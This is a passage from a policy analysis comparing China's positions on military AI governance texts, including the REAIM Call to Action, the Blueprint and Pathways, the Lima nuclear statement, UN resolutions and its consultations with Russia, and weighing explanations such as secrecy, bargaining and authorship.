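| Meaning of an autonomous weapon | Definition that applies to its own forces | Definition proposed for an international ban |
| Testing | Requirements in the public directive | Summary of general rules for equipment |
| Spending | Detailed requests to Congress, with some secret programmes | Annual total, sometimes with broad categories |

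China does have testing rules for its armed forces. New regulations on testing and evaluating military equipment took effect by Xi's order in February 2022, but state media published only a summary. The regulations apply to equipment in general, and the summary does not cover how the PLA would test a system whose behaviour its makers cannot fully predict. Chinese specialists have complained about inadequate testing, which suggests they would welcome stricter, or at least clearer, rules.

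The two countries' defence budgets also differ in how much they reveal. The Pentagon's office for autonomous warfare started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the request for the 2027 fiscal year was about $54 billion, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. That is roughly 240 times as much, and about a fifth of the defence budget that China announced for 2025. Chinese planners can read the figure and draw conclusions. China publishes one annual total for defence and has sometimes divided it into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment, but none of those categories would show a similar jump in spending on drones.

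Public documents also make public debate possible. A week after the president's memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth in a letter that a hurried revision of the Directive would endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee has since approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, but their chance of becoming law is uncertain, and the House version of the defence bill defers more to the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which works for Congress, also keeps an updated public primer on the subject.

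The United States is a demanding comparison, and Russia and Israel would probably look more like China. But other countries that guard their military secrets closely have published documents on military AI. Britain issued a policy in 2022 and detailed rules for its armed forces in 2024. India, which has endorsed neither the Blueprint nor the Pathways, released a framework in 2024 for judging whether its forces' AI systems can be trusted.

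None of these documents describes how a particular weapon performs. The American directive does not list the systems that have passed review, and the Pentagon keeps many programmes secret. An army can evidently disclose who approves its autonomous weapons without revealing how they work, so protecting secret technology is a poor reason for the PLA to withhold such rules.

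## Where the explanations predict different things

Secrecy, bargaining, authorship and the ordinary caution of a large army can each account for the broad record since 2023, but they predict different details. If the PLA's secrecy is the main cause, China should accept texts that reveal nothing about its forces and avoid those that invite questions about them, whoever drafted them. If Beijing uses military talks as leverage, its position should change as relations improve or worsen. If authorship matters most, China should accept even demanding texts when it or the UN has drafted them. If the critics are right that the contrast is overstated, China should act like other military powers on weapons and avoid burdensome commitments on civilian AI too.

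### What changed between The Hague and Seoul

China endorsed the Call to Action in February 2023 but not the Blueprint for Action in September 2024. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits and hosted these two, so the leading governments stayed much the same while the text changed. The table compares the Call with the Blueprint (REAIM, 2024).

| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 |
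|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use them |
| Spread of weapons of mass destruction | Nothing | Prevent AI from helping states or terrorists |
| Uses of most concern | None named | Weapons, combat decision support, cyber operations, electronic warfare, information operations |
| Access to military AI | Nothing | Keep harmful capabilities from "irresponsible actors" |
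| Human role | Responsibility, safeguards and oversight | The same, plus judgement and control over the use of force |
| Legal reviews | Nothing specific | Encouraged, along with confidence-building measures |
| Testing | Warning against adopting AI too early | Commitment to discuss testing protocols and national oversight |
| Data | Principles for collecting, sharing and deleting it | Agreement that more discussion is needed |
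| Other initiatives | Welcomed in general | The US declaration, the UN expert group and others, by name |

The Blueprint is stricter only in some areas. RSIS (2025) identified its treatment of nuclear control, legal reviews and data governance as most likely to shape later norms. But on data, the endorsers in The Hague had gone further, affirming that armies should handle data consistently with international law from the design phase onwards. China had accepted that, so it had no general objection to rules on how an army builds its systems.

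Each explanation fits one of the additions. If secrecy is the reason, China would not welcome legal reviews, because it publishes very little about how it reviews new weapons. The authorship explanation most obviously fits the reference to the American declaration. Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* reports that South Korean officials said the Blueprint covered much of the same ground as that declaration. A Chinese diplomat could reasonably have concluded that other governments were reintroducing Washington's principles under their own names.

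The Blueprint's passage on "irresponsible actors" attracted less notice than the nuclear one but may have mattered as much. The endorsers called for "robust control and security measures" to keep such actors, whom they did not name, from acquiring dangerous military AI. They added that these measures should not undermine fair access to AI for non-military purposes, but a government under American chip controls could still have read the passage as approving export restrictions. That autumn, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, China's representative complained in the General Assembly's disarmament committee that export controls affecting under one per cent of world trade could still cover the most advanced equipment. He was speaking about peaceful technology in general, and no Chinese official appears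 to have raised the Blueprint's wording.

The third summit, in A Coruña, should have helped to show why China withholds its endorsement, because REAIM's Pathways to Action left out three things China might have objected to. It has no nuclear passage, no reference to "irresponsible actors" and no mention of the American declaration. The related initiatives it lists are UN resolutions, the Secretary-General's report, the expert group and a commission that REAIM itself set up. China still declined to endorse it. The drafters had added provisions of the kind that would trouble a secretive army, including incident reporting, audit records and possible visits to facilities.

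That slightly favours the secrecy explanation. The evidence is weak partly because the endorsers in A Coruña said they were building on the Blueprint and agreed to promote its principles to their own industries. China would therefore have indirectly accepted the Blueprint by endorsing the new text. The United States also declined this time, which made staying out easier for China than it had been in Seoul.

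An article by the Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang supports secrecy, authorship and ordinary caution, so it does not help choose between the explanations. Besides complaining about Western rule-making, Jin wrote that military AI involves defence secrets that make any rules hard to verify, and that each country fears its adversaries would break the rules, according to Geopolitechs. He applied the points about secrecy and fear to both China and the United States.

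The wording of the texts is certain, but it is weak evidence of why China did not endorse. Nobody has published the drafts on which the Chinese delegation may have commented in Seoul, though the hosts presumably have them. Without them, an outsider cannot tell which paragraph was decisive, or whether Beijing had told its diplomats not to endorse before they saw the final version.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

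Two months after it declined to endorse the Blueprint, China affirmed with the United States in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The forum, the partner and the wording had all changed, and a later UN vote helps to separate their effects.

| Text | Authors and forum | What people must control | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, September 2024 | REAIM hosts, outside the UN | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision on use | Did not endorse |
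| Lima statement, November 2024 | China and the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Mexico, in the UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Abstained |

If the forum explained China's caution, China should have supported the UN resolution. Mexico, a developing country without nuclear weapons, proposed it in the body that Chinese diplomats recommend for military AI. China could hardly have described it as a rule made by a small group of Western countries. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt's delegate praised Mexico for a "commendable consultative process" and regretted that the nuclear states had still not supported the resolution.

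The choice of partner does not fully explain China's position either, because Beijing turned down the United States only months before agreeing with it. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that the White House had disclosed before the Seoul summit that China refused to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who had been on the American team in Geneva, said that summer that every country should sign up to the principle. The same report cites experts who said that China had signalled support at the UN for human control of powerful weapons while avoiding direct official pronouncements.

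The explanation based on the difference in wording fits best. Suppose a program sorts satellite images every morning and tells Chinese officers which American submarines have left port. It informs a decision on nuclear use but does not make one. The Lima sentence places no condition on such a program. The Blueprint's endorsers would have to keep people in control of it if they considered it critical, and the UN resolution could cover it too. In the resolution, whose operative text appears in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges the nuclear powers to publish policies that affirm the principle. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) defines those systems as including situational awareness, planning and force management.

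China thus accepted only the narrowest of the three texts. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi spoke more broadly of human control over AI but did not mention weapons. Chinese leaders seem comfortable with a broad principle about AI in general or a narrow one about a particular weapon, but they have avoided a broad principle about weapons.

More than one explanation fits this pattern. A secretive army would dislike broad language because such language leads to questions about early-warning software. But other nuclear powers disliked it too. Britain, France and the United States complained that the resolution left out the possible benefits of AI in command systems, while Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Mennesson and Harjani describe China's reasoning as similar, without quoting it. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, also abstained,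 citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. Ordinary caution therefore accounts well for the UN vote but less well for Seoul, where Britain and France endorsed the broad wording.

A weaker version of the authorship explanation is still plausible, because Chinese officials could negotiate every word of the Lima sentence, which they could not do with Mexico's resolution or the Blueprint. Bargaining could also explain the agreement, since China refused in the summer but had agreed by the time of Biden's last meeting with Xi. If China received something in return, neither government has disclosed it. Military contacts did not improve generally, as China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart within days of the Lima meeting.

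The texts and votes are public, so this case is stronger than the comparison of REAIM documents. The public record has gaps between September and November 2024. Outsiders do not know what wording the Americans had proposed earlier, who in Beijing approved the final sentence, or whether the Central Military Commission then gave the PLA's nuclear forces any instruction about software.

### The same authors at the United Nations

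After the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea took a text on military AI to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where it passed by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Only North Korea and Russia opposed it. China neither opposed it nor abstained, although it had declined a text from the same two governments two months earlier. The United Nations summary shows that both texts mention an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, and that both use the term "responsible" military AI, which Jin later called vague.

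The vote is the best evidence for China's claim that it objects to the forum. Some other governments share the concern. According to Bruun and colleagues, the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI recorded the view that initiatives outside the UN are useful but risk fragmenting discussion of the subject and undermining more inclusive work.

But the UN text was also less demanding. It mainly requested a report on governments' views and encouraged voluntary help for developing countries. Supporting it required no change in how an army reviews or tests its weapons. Testing whether the forum or the content explains China's position requires a UN text that could lead to real limits. The annual resolutions on autonomous weapons come close. Austria sponsored them, and the 30 co-sponsors in 2025 included Cuba, Venezuela and Kazakhstan, so the group was not an American bloc. China has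 abstained every year since the first vote in 2023.

The other countries that abstained with China support the argument about ordinary caution. In December 2024 they included India, Israel, Iran, Poland, Ukraine and the three Baltic states, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Many of these governments are at war, fear one or have a large stake in military technology. Authorship cannot easily explain why China abstained with them in the forum it prefers.

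China's preference for the UN therefore looks genuine, but it has not led China to support texts that point towards limits on weapons. Its conduct was similar in June 2026, when the UN held three days of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, which the United States did not attend (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary information exchange, but reached no consensus. The Chinese ambassador, Shen Jian, attended and asked for a framework based on consensus, but in Fudan University's summary of his remarks he did not choose among the measures. A UN vote on one of them, such as information exchange, would show whether China accepts from the UN what it declined from REAIM. China appears not to have faced such a vote.

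The bargaining explanation fits China's UN votes poorly. From 2023 to 2025, relations with Washington recovered, collapsed into a trade war, and then partly recovered. China still abstained on autonomous weapons each December, while the United States changed its votes. If Beijing were trading its positions on military AI for concessions elsewhere, its votes should have changed more.

Of the five cases, this one deserves the most confidence because governments vote in public. However, the United Nations press summaries name only the states that oppose or abstain, so China's support for the general resolutions is inferred from its absence from both lists. A vote alongside more than 160 other governments is also weak evidence of how strongly China supports the resolutions.

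### Consultations with Russia

Chinese and Russian officials have discussed military AI at least twice. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *On Russian-Chinese consultations regarding the use of AI technologies* (2024) is the original report of the first meeting, held in Beijing on 1 February 2024, three months before China's Geneva session with the Americans. In three short paragraphs, the ministry says the two sides met "in an inter-agency format", compared their doctrines and initiatives on the military use of AI, and paid particular attention to coordination in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons.

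Almost everything known about the meeting comes from Moscow. Zhou's *Russia and China compare notes on ‘military use of artificial intelligence’*, in the South China Morning Post, reports that the Russians did not say which officials took part. The Decoder's *Russia and China discuss military use of artificial intelligence* says the Chinese statement did not mention military AI.

More is public about the second meeting, held in Moscow on 20 November 2025. Konstantin Vorontsov, from the Russian Foreign Ministry's arms control department, and his Chinese counterpart, Li Chijiang, led the delegations, according to TASS's *Russia, China hold consultations on military applications of AI*. Li also led the Chinese delegation to A Coruña eleven weeks later.

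All the explanations predict that China would talk more readily to Russia than to the United States. Secrecy matters less with a partner than with a likely opponent, and refusing to talk to Moscow would give China no leverage over Washington. Friendly governments routinely consult each other, and the United States convened the endorsers of its declaration for the same purpose. The authorship explanation specifically predicts that China and Russia would prepare positions for a body in which both have a veto. The agenda matches this, since the expert group is the only forum named in the Russian accounts of either meeting.

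The contrast with the Pentagon is also smaller than it first appears. The Pentagon asked for talks between armed forces, whereas Foreign Ministry officials led the Moscow consultations. The meeting in Beijing was described as "inter-agency", which may or may not mean that military officers attended. The two militaries did hold a strategic consultation by video on 26 November 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, Russian militaries hold strategic consultation via video link* (2026) does not mention AI, but it is only three paragraphs long, so this is weak evidence that AI was not discussed. There is no public evidence that the PLA has told Russian officers how its AI systems work. Chinese arms control diplomats have held dedicated official meetings on military AI with Moscow and, as far as is known, none with Washington.

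Russia probably also overstated how closely it and China agree. Its ministry reported "the proximity of Russian and Chinese approaches" in 2024 and a high level of mutual understanding in 2025. The two countries share some positions in the expert group, such as insisting on the word "lethal". But Russia opposed all three of the Assembly's resolutions on military AI in December 2025, while China opposed none. Klare described Russia's representative in Geneva in June 2026 as "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures, whereas China says it wants a binding treaty eventually.

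In 2024, Beijing left military AI out of its account of talks that, according to Russia, were only about military AI. Its failure to mention a military commitment after Xi met Trump in Shenzhen is therefore weaker evidence that Xi made none. But China does not always leave out military AI, since it published the Lima statement.

Chinese specialists also talk to Americans unofficially. On 15 and 16 November 2025, days before the Moscow consultations, more than 30 people met in Dubai for one such dialogue. They used scenarios to sort AI risks into tiers and compared what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). In July 2026 CISS, which is part of Tsinghua University, held a seminar on governing military AI that brought together the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences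 and the UN's disarmament research institute (CISS, 2026). A PLA institution is therefore willing to discuss military AI with foreigners, at least at a Chinese university and with a UN body, so the topic itself is not secret.

### Civilian commitments that would cost something

China's international promises on civilian AI have so far required little sacrifice. A better test of its openness would be a commitment that slowed its companies, embarrassed its regulators or gave foreigners a say. Plausible examples are mandatory tests for dangerous abilities, reports of incidents to other governments, and limits on releasing open models.

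The argument that China's openness is shallow predicts that China would refuse or delay all three. The authorship explanation predicts that China would accept the burdens under rules it wrote or negotiated as an equal, but reject them under American rules. The secrecy and bargaining explanations predict less here because none of the three need involve the PLA, although an incident report about a model that the army also used could become awkward.

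China's testing rules already impose real burdens at home, but the compulsory tests mostly cover political and other content. The planned mandatory standard for AI agents could change that focus. The evidence so far supports both explanations, because China developed the tests itself and the strictest ones mainly protect the Party.

Reporting incidents to foreigners is the closest thing to a current test of these explanations. The channel that China and the United States agreed on in September 2026 still has no public rules, so neither government has had to give anything up yet. Before the talks began, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out the clearest Chinese terms for cooperation. According to AI Safety in China's summary, she accepted exchanges on incident reporting, model evaluation and adversarial testing, provided they were mutual. She also wanted cooperation to concentrate on a few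 high-risk subjects, including red lines for AI in nuclear command. Her list therefore covers both civilian and military AI, which the two governments have kept separate in their official talks.

Other Chinese specialists were enthusiastic about cooperation in general. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, urged joint work on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, warned that a loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological or financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective framework. Cai, by contrast, objects to a closed club of powers. These are serious statements, but none would require a company to change what it does.

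Limits on open models would be the hardest commitment for China to make, because a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. If a laboratory in Beijing found, a week before release, that its new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, an effective rule would require it to keep the model private or remove the ability first. The company would lose users. If this happened often, it would also weaken one of the main things China offers developing countries. TC260's 2025 advice on open models was much weaker than such a rule, and Cai was wary of restrictions.

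A refusal to limit open models would still be hard to interpret. It might show indifference to the danger, concern for Chinese companies' business, or a fair suspicion that the rule would favour American companies that keep their best models closed. There appears to be no public case of Chinese regulators stopping the release of an open model because it was too dangerous, or of knowingly letting a dangerous one through. The Cyberspace Administration's private communications with developers could settle much of this, but outsiders do not have them.

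### The cases compared

Most of the missing evidence concerns who decided against the Blueprint. If the PLA or the Central Military Commission vetoed it, secrecy would become a much more likely explanation. If the Foreign Ministry's arms control department recommended against it because of who had drafted it, authorship would become a much more likely one. Beijing has not published its instructions to the delegations in Seoul and A Coruña, or any PLA order that puts human control of AI into practice. There is also no public Chinese record of the Pentagon's two requests for talks.

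In the table, "fits" means that events matched what the explanation predicts, and "partly" means that some of them did. The "contrast overstated" column combines two arguments: that China's military caution is ordinary and that its civilian openness is shallow.

| Case | Secrecy | Bargaining | Authorship | Contrast overstated | Confidence in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action and Blueprint | Partly | No clear prediction | Partly | Partly | Low: no drafts are public |
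| Nuclear control in Seoul and Lima | Fits | Partly | Partly | Partly | Medium: texts are public, reasons are not |
| UN votes and REAIM | Fits | Against | Partly | Partly | Fairly high: governments voted in public |
| Consultations with Russia | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Low: mostly Moscow's account |
| Costly civilian commitments | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Fits so far | Fits so far | Low: hardly tested |
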